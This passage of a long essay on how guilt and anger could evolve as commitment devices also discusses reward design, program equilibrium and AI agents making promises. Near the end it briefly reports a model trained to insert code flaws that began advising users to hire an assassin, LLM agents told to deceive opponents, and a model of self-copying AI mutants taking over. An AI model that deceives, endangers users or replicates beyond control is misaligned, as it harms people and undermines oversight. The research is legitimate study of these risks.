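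Skyrms's model can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish between people who refuse out of anger, policy or reflex. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, makes this objection to Skyrms's similar model of fair division. In that model, selection removes greedy mutants, but this doesn't explain why anyone would resent them. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, suggest that Skyrms's models may explain why people value things other than material gain, rather than why they act irrationally, though the mathematics is consistent with both readings.

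Kitcher also doubts that our ancestors played such games in isolation. Others would have watched and chosen future partners partly by what they saw. A weak animal might then do best to accept poor offers, because accepting them would bring it more offers.

### Preferences that suit a rule

In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) let preferences and ways of handling uncertainty evolve together. Their agents played thousands of random games with two players and two actions. Some agents cared about their own payoff, some about the total, some about the difference between the players' payoffs, and some about regret, meaning how much more they could have earned by choosing differently. Some assumed that the other player was equally likely to take either action, while others made no assumption about what the other player would do and chose the action with the best worst case.

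Suppose option A pays 10 or 0, depending on what the other player does, and option B always pays 1. An agent who cares about payoffs and expects the worst takes B, because 1 is better than 0. An agent who cares about regret takes A, because it could miss out on at most 1 by choosing A but 9 by choosing B.

When every agent chose by the worst case, regret was the only evolutionarily stable preference. When all the types competed and mutations were rare, three types made up nearly the whole population:

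| Preference | Belief about the other player | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least regret | no idea | 28% |
| Least regret | even odds | 38% |
| Highest payoff | even odds | 28% |

The agents in the last two rows always act alike, so selection can't favour one over the other. For anyone with definite odds, the option with the least expected regret is also the one with the highest expected payoff. The second type is probably more common than the third because it is one mutation away from the first type rather than two.

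These agents couldn't see one another's types, so the model doesn't address commitment. But it does show that selection can favour a preference because it compensates for how an agent chooses, since regret helped only agents who judged each option by its worst case.

Mohlin and Rigos (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Preferences as Heuristics* for agents that sometimes misjudge which of two acts has the higher payoff. The smaller the difference seems, the more often these agents get it wrong. Suppose cheating would gain 1 half the time and lose 3 the other half. An agent might cheat in 62 percent of the good cases and 18 percent of the bad ones, for an average gain of 0.04. If it also dislikes cheating as much as losing 2, the same error-prone process leads it to cheat in 38 percent of the good cases and 8 percent of the bad ones, and its average gain rises to about 0.07. This dislike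 is useful even if nobody else can see it. An agent that never made mistakes would do best without any bias, so a preference can also substitute for better judgement.

### Functional reasoners under selection

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between causal and functional reasoners. He also discussed evidential decision theory, the other standard theory, in which an agent picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome, but left it out of the simulations because of its problems and unpopularity.

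His first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. Of the 10,000 agents, a third were functional reasoners, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as causal reasoners would. Each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90 percent of the time. Functional agents assumed that another functional agent with the same signal would reach the same conclusion, so they cooperated with partners who seemed to be functional agents and defected against everyone else.

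In the first generation, functional agents averaged 6.8, causal agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and the functional agents came to dominate the population. They also did so when the signal was right only about 65 percent of the time. When it was right 60 percent of the time or less, they always defected and did as well as causal agents.

When causal agents started as a large majority, functional agents took longer to win. Topper reports that the ratio stayed at about nine to one when he switched off mutation, and that functional agents began to cooperate with each other only when the two types were about equally common. Random mutation therefore seems to have evened out the numbers first, after which selection favoured functional agents.

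The second game has the structure of Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent sees two transparent boxes. The first always contains 1,000. The second contains 10,000 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box behind on seeing both full, and is empty otherwise. When the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, functional agents leave the 1,000 behind if both boxes are full, and average 9,910. Causal agents take whatever they see and average 1,100. Functional agents quickly took over. In theory, they do better at these payoffs whenever the predictor is right more than about 53 percent of the time. With random payoffs and accuracies, they quickly came to dominate in three of six runs.

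In the third game, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78 percent functional and 22 percent causal agents. This is the weakest of the three tests because Topper programmed the causal agents to ignore each other when estimating the average, which he admits makes their behaviour rather shallow. A causal reasoner who knew how others like him reasoned could have included their guesses in the estimate.

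Topper's simulations support the claim that a visible disposition to cooperate can spread through a change in reasoning. But none of his agents had altered preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that reasoned step by step but felt guilty about defecting against anyone who seemed to be of its own type could have made the same choices as a functional agent and done just as well. The simulations also didn't include mimics that sent the functional signal and then defected, which would have earned 10 from most of the functional agents they met. In the game with the boxes, the predictor did not have to evolve, and mimics could not deceive it any more often than other agents could.

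### Causal minds and selected policies

One informal argument is that selection should produce causal reasoners. The first organisms presumably had simple instincts to always do a certain thing. As life became more complicated, organisms could no longer feasibly inherit a separate response to every situation, so a mind that could work out its own responses had an advantage. The obvious way to do this is to predict what each possible act would lead to and choose the one with the best result, which is roughly what a causal reasoner does. The argument is weaker where others predict how an agent will choose, and people who find the argument plausible admit that causal reasoners may do badly there.

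The opposing argument is that selection favours the way of behaving that does best over a whole lifetime, rather than the best act in each situation. That includes the effect of the behaviour on how others treat the agent. In this respect selection resembles an updateless agent, who acts on the policy that looked best in advance. Suppose the predictor in Topper's game has left the large box empty. An angry person might refuse the small box in revenge, and lose 1,000. But if the predictor wants to avoid this and can identify such people in advance, their anger makes them less likely to face an empty box, so they benefit from the policy without having thought about it.

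Both arguments can be right, because the first is about how an individual chooses and the second is about how that individual came to be the way it is. Selection for taking revenge could produce causal reasoners with a temper. The second argument therefore shows only that selection might produce people who sometimes act like updateless reasoners, not that it would produce actual updateless reasoners.

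Even that resemblance is limited, because selection can only favour policies that mutation has produced and that did well in the past. An updateless agent could work out a policy for a situation that none of its ancestors had faced.

Functional reasoning and selection may also differ in which individuals count as copies. A functional reasoner takes account of anyone who reasons in the same way, whereas selection favours helping another only if it benefits the helper or others who inherit the same tendency. If two strangers reason alike, but not because of anything they both inherited, selection does not favour a sacrifice by one for the other.

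### Telling a motive from a rule

If guilt and a planning rule lead to the same acts in every game people face, and use the same resources, selection can't favour one over the other. We also can't tell them apart by watching people play those games. Evidence has to come from situations where the two lead to different acts, or from how people reach their choices.

An experimenter could give a trustee the money and convince him that the truster knew nothing about him and had decided by tossing a coin. His plan can't have influenced her, so a planner would keep the money, while a guilt-prone trustee might still return it. The experimenter could also study people whose feelings have been dulled by drugs or injury but who reason as well as before. If they stopped keeping promises that others could see they intended to keep, this would suggest that their feelings had made them keep such promises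 before.

A third possibility, suggested by Barrett and colleagues, is that people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they think, "the other player is just like me, so whatever I do, he'll do too." This is evidential reasoning, and it needs neither guilt nor a plan. It fits the finding by Manson and colleagues that people usually expect a partner to make the same choice as they do. But it doesn't explain why trustees return money. The trustee has already seen what the truster did, so his own choice gives him no new evidence about hers.

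The cases that would distinguish guilt from planning are also a problem for the view that selection favoured neither. A truster sometimes hands over money even when she can't read the trustee, perhaps because most people she has dealt with were honest. A planner then does better than a guilt-prone trustee. If this happened often among our ancestors, planners who were as easy to read as guilt-prone people in other encounters should have left more offspring. If people are nevertheless moved by guilt, either such planners never arose or they had some disadvantage that these models leave out.

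## Limits on selection that favour changing what an agent wants

A planner has to know things that a guilt-prone trustee doesn't, such as how well other people can read him. This could be the disadvantage that the models leave out. Economists have studied similar disadvantages in the simpler case of an animal choosing what to eat, with nobody else involved. They ask why animals evolved to want things like food, when they might instead have inherited a fixed response to every situation, or wanted only descendants and worked out how to have them.

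### Nature as an employer

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare nature with the owner of a firm. The manager knows much more than the owner about the daily business, so the owner leaves decisions to him and tries to make him want the firm to do well. Similarly, selection cannot respond to what happens around an animal during its lifetime, but the animal can, and its inherited wants reflect what benefited its ancestors. An owner has to pay a manager to care about profits, whereas selection can change what an animal cares about. (Nature doesn't literally know or plan anything. Animals that wanted useful things left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the wants.)

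Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows how wants help an animal adapt to conditions that none of its ancestors met. The animal repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown results, such as two places to look for food. If its satisfaction with each result matches the average number of offspring that result would produce, it can follow a simple rule: try the options in turn, track how much more total satisfaction one has given than the other, and settle on the one that is ahead once the gap is large enough. Over many repetitions, no other rule produces more offspring, and this one requires no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that under any rule that does this well in all conditions, the animal must choose as though it valued results by the average number of offspring they would produce.

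The animal has too few offspring to learn much by counting them, so counting is a poor substitute for satisfaction. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A produces two offspring with a probability of 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with a probability of 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and chooses at random after a tie ends up with A only two thirds of the time. After committing, it averages 14/9, or about 1.56, offspring. An animal born preferring A averages 5/3, or about 1.67. After ten generations, its line would be about twice as large as the first animal's.

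*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares wants with the scores used by the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not look ahead to the end of the game, so it scored the pieces and positions it could reach within a few moves. Similarly, an animal can't work out how a meal will affect the number of its grandchildren, but it can tell whether it likes the meal.

### Why people want food and not only children

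People's ancestors had long experience that food was good for them, but only the individual knows where food is today. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider several ways of combining these two kinds of information. If people were born knowing everything their ancestors' experience could teach them, offspring would be the only thing they needed to want. If they instead inherited the right response to every situation, they would not need to draw their own conclusions.

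Rayo and Robson think it is unrealistic for people to be born with either knowledge of what helps them reproduce or a set response to every situation. Nobody is born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system will have healthier children, and the list of responses would be immense. But selection can shape what people want, and people can then pursue it using what they learn. For example, mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good, so a person can choose well without knowing why.

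Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, a want with a simple form is enough. The person values

offspring + a bonus for the act itself

where the bonus reflects ancestral experience and does not depend on local information. Someone who maximises this sum using only local information makes the same choice as someone who has both kinds of information and wants only offspring. He would, however, accept fewer expected offspring in return for more food.

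In the paper's examples, ancestral experience gets more weight when it is more precise than what the individual can find out. In a later version, Rayo and Robson dispute the common view that people want things in proportion to how much those things contribute to fitness. People might have no particular liking for something very useful if they could easily see its usefulness for themselves.

### Wants that correct mistaken beliefs

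In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), Samuelson and Swinkels study animals that draw the wrong conclusions from what they see. If an animal perfectly understood all causes and odds, a desire for descendants alone would serve it better than any liking for food or sex. When its beliefs are faulty, such likings can correct its choices.

In one of their examples, an animal can eat some food or leave it. If it eats, its chance of surviving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it judges this chance correctly. Its chance of surviving without the food is always one third, but it has no useful information about this, so its guess is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

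If the animal wants only to survive, it eats whenever eating seems safer than going without, and it survives half the time. If it also likes food, it eats whenever the chance of surviving the meal, plus the value it places on eating, is greater than its guess at the chance of surviving without the meal.

| Liking for food | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1/3 | 52.5% |
| 2/3 | 51.2% |
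| 1 (it always eats) | 50.0% |
| 0, but it knows the true odds | 55.6% |

Without a liking for food, the animal is undecided when eating and going without seem equally safe. But in those cases its average chance of surviving is one in two if it eats and only one in three if it doesn't, so it would do better to eat. With a liking of 1/3, it is undecided only when the choices really are equally safe on average, and no other strength of liking does better. An animal that knew the true odds would not need a liking for food.

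A want is therefore useful only if it corrects mistakes in close decisions, where it can change what the animal does. Samuelson and Swinkels show that even an animal whose beliefs are right on average may need likes or dislikes. When its information is nearly worthless, the most useful want can be an overwhelming one. They suggest this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking.

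The best strength of a desire can also vary with the circumstances. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but underestimate the risk of passing up a meal, since famine can follow many years of plenty. He does better if a steak tempts him more when it is in front of him than when he would have to hunt for it. Samuelson and Swinkels think people may get carried away in the heat of the moment for a similar reason.

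Selection could in principle correct an agent's beliefs instead of changing what it wants, but this is much harder. If animals vary in how much they like carrots, selection will favour the most useful degree of liking, however complicated the reasons carrots are healthy. Evolving inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects would take trial and error among vastly more possibilities. Better reasoning could replace some of this knowledge, but larger brains use more energy, make childbirth more dangerous and take longer to mature.

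Promises raise the same difficulty. A person may face only a few serious temptations, and he may never hear about the deals he lost because people distrusted him. Suppose trusters judge trustees correctly 80 percent of the time. In the trust game, an honest trustee then averages 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and one who plans to cheat averages 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. A planner who thinks trusters are right only 60 percent of the time expects 1.6 from honesty and 1.8 from cheating, so he plans to cheat and averages 1.4. A trustee with enough guilt to stay honest averages 1.8 without having to estimate how accurate trusters are.

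This advantage depends on stable conditions. If people's ability to judge one another changed quickly, or differed greatly from one group to the next, a planner who noticed this could do better than someone with a fixed level of guilt.

### Building on what already exists

The order in which wants and reasoning evolved may also have favoured feelings. Robson argues that wants came before much reasoning did. Reward centres lie in old parts of the brain such as the limbic system, whereas deliberate decisions depend on the frontal lobes, which expanded more recently in humans. He also finds it hard to imagine reasoning becoming more powerful in a creature that had no preferences yet, since it would have wanted nothing that reasoning could help it get.

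Selection modifies existing creatures and can't plan ahead. A post on Econlib (2005) imagines a solitary primate that already feels lust and would fight less in a group if it also evolved guilt. Adding a feeling to an animal that already has others seems a smaller change than replacing the way it makes decisions.

Each change must also be useful when it appears, or at least do no harm. Even slight guilt can be useful because real temptations vary in size, whereas in the trust game the temptation is fixed and guilt has no effect until it is worse than losing 1. If the gain from cheating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, guilt as bad as losing 0.1 keeps a trustee honest in 5 percent of his dealings, and guilt as bad as losing 0.2 does so in 10 percent. Each small increase makes him trustworthy in a few more deals, which benefits him as long as trusters can tell.

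A planner, by contrast, is trustworthy only if he can predict the truster, compare plans and stick to the best one. Prediction and planning are useful for many other things, so they could have evolved separately. But by the time people could stick to their plans, guilt may already have been producing most of the trust that was possible.

This argument is better at explaining why feelings came first than why planning never replaced them. It also gives no reason to think that the first person to feel guilt had an advantage over the first reliable planner if nobody could recognise either of them.

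### Vromen's criticism

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson assumes what he sets out to explain. The animal in Robson's model already feels satisfaction and can keep a running total of it over many trials, which even modern people might not do accurately. An animal with no memory for past satisfaction might repeat a choice that pleased it, switch after one that didn't, and go on switching forever. Vromen concludes that the model really explains why better reasoning would help a creature that already has wants.

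He also sees no evidence that our ancestors competed with creatures whose choices were genetically fixed. Robson argues that such creatures would need a separate instruction for every pair of foods, which means 45 instructions for 10 foods and 4,950 for 100. A creature with wants needs only one value for each food. Vromen replies that fixed responses need not work pair by pair, and that comparing values takes effort with every choice.

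Vromen thinks Robson overlooks a third possibility, that people have many specialised mental mechanisms, each responding to a particular kind of problem. For example, people often misapply a simple rule of logic but do much better when the task is to catch someone cheating on an agreement. Such mechanisms combine wants and reasoning, and Tooby and Cosmides describe anger as one. If guilt is similar, it changes both what people want and how they think, and there may be no clear answer to whether selection acted on preferences or on a decision rule.

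These objections weaken Robson's account of how wants first appeared. They weaken Samuelson and Swinkels's account less, because it need only assume that an animal acts on beliefs that are sometimes wrong. Vromen accepts that Robson's conclusions may be right. He also suggests that basic emotions may be a permanent part of the mind even if tastes for particular goods are not, so his criticism is compatible with an inherited tendency to feel guilt or anger.

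### Experiments with learning programs

Computer scientists have found similar benefits from altered motives in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. The reward is a number the designer attaches to events. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched for the reward that led a program to do best by the designer's standard, rather than making the obvious choice of rewarding exactly what the designer wants.

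In one task, the program controlled an agent on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the agent had to eat it on the step after opening the box or the food escaped. The designer judged the agent by how many times it ate in its lifetime. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. When food was available throughout the agent's lifetime, this function gave 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten, 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, and slightly less than zero the rest of the time.

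An agent rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed again. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate more. In another version of the task, where the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, the agent with the best reward opened them anyway, so it already knew the route when food appeared. Too strong an interest in boxes was harmful, since some rewards led agents to open more boxes and left them less time to eat.

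The other task was to find worms on nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm at the end of a corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could not see a worm until it reached the right square, and it did not remember which corridors it had checked. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. An agent that moved at random averaged 61. An agent with the best reward, which gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to doing things it had not done recently, averaged 409.

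### What happens when the limits are removed

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. This time the agent could see the worm, which was never more than eight steps away. An agent that couldn't plan moved at random, so the reward made no difference. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead did best with the designer's own reward. At planning depths in between, a reward for trying something new helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

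They also tested agents that could plan far ahead but had other limits. The table shows worms eaten per 10,000 steps, over runs of 200,000 steps.

| Task | The agent's limit | Designer's reward | Best reward | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden worm | doesn't remember where it has looked | 0.1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | can't tell two dark squares apart | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Wind | doesn't learn that the wind depends on where the worm is | 335 | 806 | 826 |

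In the hidden worm task, the benchmark is an agent that keeps track of where it has looked. In the other two tasks, it is the best result an agent can get while avoiding the difficult squares.

In the dark room, an agent with the designer's reward kept leaving by the side it had entered, though it expected to come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the agent's predictions often failed, so the agent took the longer way round. The penalty works rather like a fear of the dark. An agent with the reward tuned to the dark room also did well in the wind, where it collected 782 worms, so a motive that makes up for one weakness can be useful in more than one setting.

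Sorg and colleagues conjecture that altered rewards never help an agent without limits. Such an agent, if given the designer's own reward, already finds the behaviour that scores highest by the designer's standard, so no other reward can improve on it. A limited agent may pursue a goal in a way that serves that goal badly, so a different reward could lead it to behave better by the designer's standard.

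These experiments show which motives would be useful, but not how selection would find them. The researchers chose the events that a reward could depend on, partly because they expected those events to help, and then searched the possibilities systematically. An evolving population would have to start from the motives it already had.

### Two reasons for altered motives

Altered motives have a different kind of advantage when the agent deals with a truster, who, unlike the worms in these tasks, cares what the agent wants. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, distinguishes preferences that make up for limits on computation and information from visible preferences that serve as commitments. He focuses on the first kind because he thinks mimics threaten any explanation that depends on visible preferences.

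Limits on selection explain why guilt is useful in Frank's argument from impulsiveness. They also explain why one general motive can outperform many habits in the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues.

Evidence from brain injuries also suggests that feelings help people choose well when they have nobody to influence. In an experiment that Robson describes, Antonio Damasio and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses, and were profitable overall. The other two gave larger gains, but their occasional losses were so large that people lost money overall. Healthy people began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, and the electrical conductance of their skin changed, which is a sign of emotion. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain did not react this way, and kept drawing from the bad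 decks even after they understood that this was a mistake. Robson contrasts Damasio's view of emotions with Frank's view that they are commitment devices.

A want that compensates for an agent's limited reasoning works even if it is hidden, and becomes unnecessary as his reasoning improves. But if a want works by influencing other people, they have to be able to see it, and the agent may still need it however well he reasons. In the trust game, visible guilt raises even a flawless reasoner's payoff from 1 to 2, because the truster's decision depends on what the reasoner will want to do once he has the money.

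Sorg and colleagues' conjecture doesn't cover this case. It assumes that the agent's results depend on what the agent does, but the trustee's results also depend on what the truster knows about him before he acts. A reward that maximised his material payoff would penalise cheating by more than 1, even though he has no limits to make up for.

A different decision rule could influence the truster too, since a planner whom she can read also gets 2. The need to influence others therefore explains why some kind of commitment is useful, but not why it takes the form of a feeling. Limits on knowledge and on what selection could easily change may explain that. A trustee who feels guilt doesn't have to estimate how well others can read him, and selection could have strengthened guilt gradually in animals that already had other feelings.

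## Whether designed agents face the same limits

Selection acted on animals that already had feelings, and it could only keep changes that did no harm when they appeared. The designer of an artificial agent can skip the intermediate steps. If she wants a trustee that returns the money, she can write that rule into its program without giving it anything like guilt. She can also publish the program, so that a truster doesn't have to judge the agent by its manner. If she runs identical copies of the agent, each copy can predict how the others will decide. An agent whose program everyone can inspect also has much less need than a human planner to estimate how well others can read it. On this argument, artificial agents could make believable promises and threats without altered motives.

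### Programs that read each other

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out one version of this idea in 2004. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program, which reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*).

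The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, two players who submit it get 4 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single encounter, even between players who care only about their own payoffs.

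A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle. If one player adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though they would otherwise have behaved identically. The ability to read programs also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sturdier program, FairBot, which other researchers introduced in 2014. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, both can prove that they will cooperate if a proof of their cooperation exists. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns this conditional statement into a proof that they do cooperate. Gauthier's critics objected that if two people each cooperate only when the other does, it is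 equally consistent for both to defect. FairBots avoid this problem, but only by searching for proofs, and no general method can determine what every possible program will do.

Later versions use simulation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents that choose by predicting what other agents will do, and cite 2025 work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer on when such agents are in equilibrium. If two programs each simulated the other before choosing, they would never finish. One solution is for each program to cooperate without simulating 5 percent of the time, and otherwise to simulate the other program and copy its choice. Between two such programs, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets 6 against such a program 5 percent of the time and 2 otherwise, an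 average of 2.2, which is less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. Adding a blank line to either program's code does not change the result.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read programs without a proof or an exact match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate about strategies that made random choices.

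In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds, after which each agent saw the other's code and wrote a new program, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception wherever it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and a grid game in which players can take each other's coins.

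The deceptive agents gained only moderately from the cooperative ones, although they wrote nearly all the programs designed to mislead an opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both types.

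The ten contests are weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first contest and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards variants of tit for tat, which need only a record of past moves. Ten rounds of play give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate, whereas Tennenholtz's programs can cooperate in a single encounter.

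Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's program in response to its partner's code. They report that this worked in several coordination games and in a foraging task where agents have to work together. But a partner in a coordination game has little to gain by breaking an agreement, so success in those games doesn't show that readable code can make an agent keep a promise when it would gain by breaking it.

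### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Publishing a program commits an agent only if the agent actually runs that program. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss certificates that would certify an agent's properties, but they list as an open question how anyone could check that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with. They also point out that if a commitment works by changing an agent so that it will take a certain action, the agent's user could shut it down before it acts.

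Certificates can attract mimics too. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate turned out to be less trustworthy than sites without it, so relying on the certificate would have been worse than ignoring it.

Most current AI agents also don't consist of readable rules. They run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical settings. Lin and colleagues note that different settings can produce the same behaviour, and that one network can't interpret another's settings. Publishing the settings would therefore reveal much less than publishing Tennenholtz's program.

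Even the developers may not know what such an agent wants. Hadfield and Koh compare training to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. They mention a model that researchers trained to put security flaws in computer code. It also began suggesting that users who had trouble with their spouses hire an assassin, though nobody had trained it to do so.

Like selection, training strengthens whatever produces good results, so it could reinforce either a guilt-like motive or a planning rule if both lead an agent to return the money. Training also builds on what is already there. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of guilt and anger, and later training adjusts what it has learned. Sorg and colleagues also found that altered rewards helped their learning programs when those programs had limited memory or foresight. Developers could therefore produce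 agents with something like altered motives even if they meant only to teach them a rule.

Giving different models the same rules doesn't ensure the same conduct either. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other model bid close to its true value but matched it exactly only once.

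### Choosing an agent's motives

Designers may also alter motives on purpose. Schelling saw that a person can gain by having someone with different incentives bargain for him. Hadfield and Koh add that it usually helps to choose someone less desperate to reach a deal. An employer has limited control over what a human negotiator wants, but the designer of an AI agent can in principle choose its preferences quite freely.

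Even a designer free of evolution's limits may want to give an agent a bad temper, for the same reason that selection favored one. Suppose two owners send agents to divide 4 euros. If one agent visibly hates any share below 3, the other does best to accept 1. But if both owners choose such agents, no division satisfies both agents, and both owners get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a "race to the bottom".

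Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent could give its future self different preferences because that self would then serve its present goals better. A trustee that wanted only money could use its reasoning to give itself a guilt-like dislike of cheating, show the truster the change, and earn 2 instead of 1.

Competition between sellers will also affect which agents people use. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value depends on which agents other people have. Some agents may work best with others of their own type, which would help a type that is already common. Others may sell well because they exploit a popular type well. A seller could also offer agents that keep prices high when several firms use them. Buyers might therefore favour trustworthy agents in one market and exploitative ones in another.

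The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes studied a harsher kind of competition, in which AI can copy itself. In their model, as Hadfield and Koh summarise it, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some mutant machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish the mutants from sound machines, market prices don't keep the mutants out. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, AI produces only more AI, and people have nothing left to consume. Like the mimics that threaten Frank's cooperators, the mutants spread because buyers mistake them for sound machines.

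### Selection among written principles

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested whether concern for humans could survive selection if agents could read one another's principles. He describes the visibility of an AI's preferences, unlike that of an animal's, as a design choice. In his simulation, a language model ran 100 farms, each with a short written list of principles called a constitution. Half the farms grew barley and half grew hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm had to trade to make beer. Each farm then decided how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms closed every round, and new farms inherited the constitutions of existing ones, most likely those of the biggest investors.

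Farms could read a partner's constitution before trading. The model revised the constitutions after every round and sometimes rewrote a principle from scratch. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each of four starting constitutions, with 100 rounds per run.

| Starting constitution | Beer given to humans | Successful trades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give humans at least half | 13.9% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't promise to give | 21.6% | 92% |
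| Also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 26.7% | 76% |
| The same, but give less and trade more freely when others give little | 33.0% | 77% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline in giving but didn't stop it. With the first three constitutions, farms gave about 6 percent of their beer to humans in the last 20 rounds. In most constitutions, the commitments to humans weakened or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best, without the constitutions becoming openly selfish.

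A simple version of the model explains why the strict farms in the third row are vulnerable. They trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only with other selfish farms. If the strict farms give away half their beer, they expand faster than selfish ones only while they make up more than two thirds of the population. Mutations will eventually push them below that level, and then they have few partners but still give away half their beer. The flexible farms in the last row do better because they give less and are less choosy when outnumbered.

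A trustee known to feel guilt gets money from trusters, while these farms get nothing back from the humans they feed. The decline in giving is therefore weak evidence that a visible conscience would disappear among artificial agents that deal with one another. But it shows that making principles readable is not enough to preserve them. Chassang also doubts that outsiders could easily check whether a published constitution governs every decision an AI makes.

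### An AI that cannot defect

Another way to make a promise believable is to remove the option of breaking it. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study people who use AI agents to play a single prisoner's dilemma with strangers. Each person chooses either an ordinary AI, which can cooperate or defect, or a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. The players see each other's choice before the game. A moral AI doesn't need a conscience or the reasoning ability to stick to a plan, because it cannot defect.

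Some of the people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at *b* more than its material payoff. Nobody can tell the two types apart. If *b* is 3, a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 4 + 3 = 7, which is better than the 6 she could get by cheating. When she thinks a stranger will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 7*p* to her and defecting is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*. She therefore cooperates only if *p* is at least 2/3. In general, the threshold is

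(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*),

where *T* is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, *R* from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection and *S* from being cheated.

Without AI, selfish people always defect, so conditional cooperators also defect if they make up less than two thirds of the population, in which case everyone earns 2.

A moral AI changes this because a conditional cooperator who meets one knows that it will cooperate, and she prefers to do the same. Suppose conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population. The first of them to adopt moral AI gets 7 from others of her type and 0 from selfish people, an average of 7*x*. Without it she would get 2, so adopting it is worthwhile if *x* is above 2/7. The general threshold is (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*). Moral AI can therefore start cooperation when conditional cooperators are about 29 percent of the population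 instead of 67 percent.

Selfish people never choose a moral AI, since it would stop them from cheating. Some conditional cooperators also keep an ordinary AI. They cooperate with moral AIs and defect against other ordinary AIs, so selfish people can't exploit them. The next table shows the material payoffs, which leave out *b* because it doesn't affect selection.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Of these, share using moral AI | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
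| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 73% | 2.53 | 3.76 |
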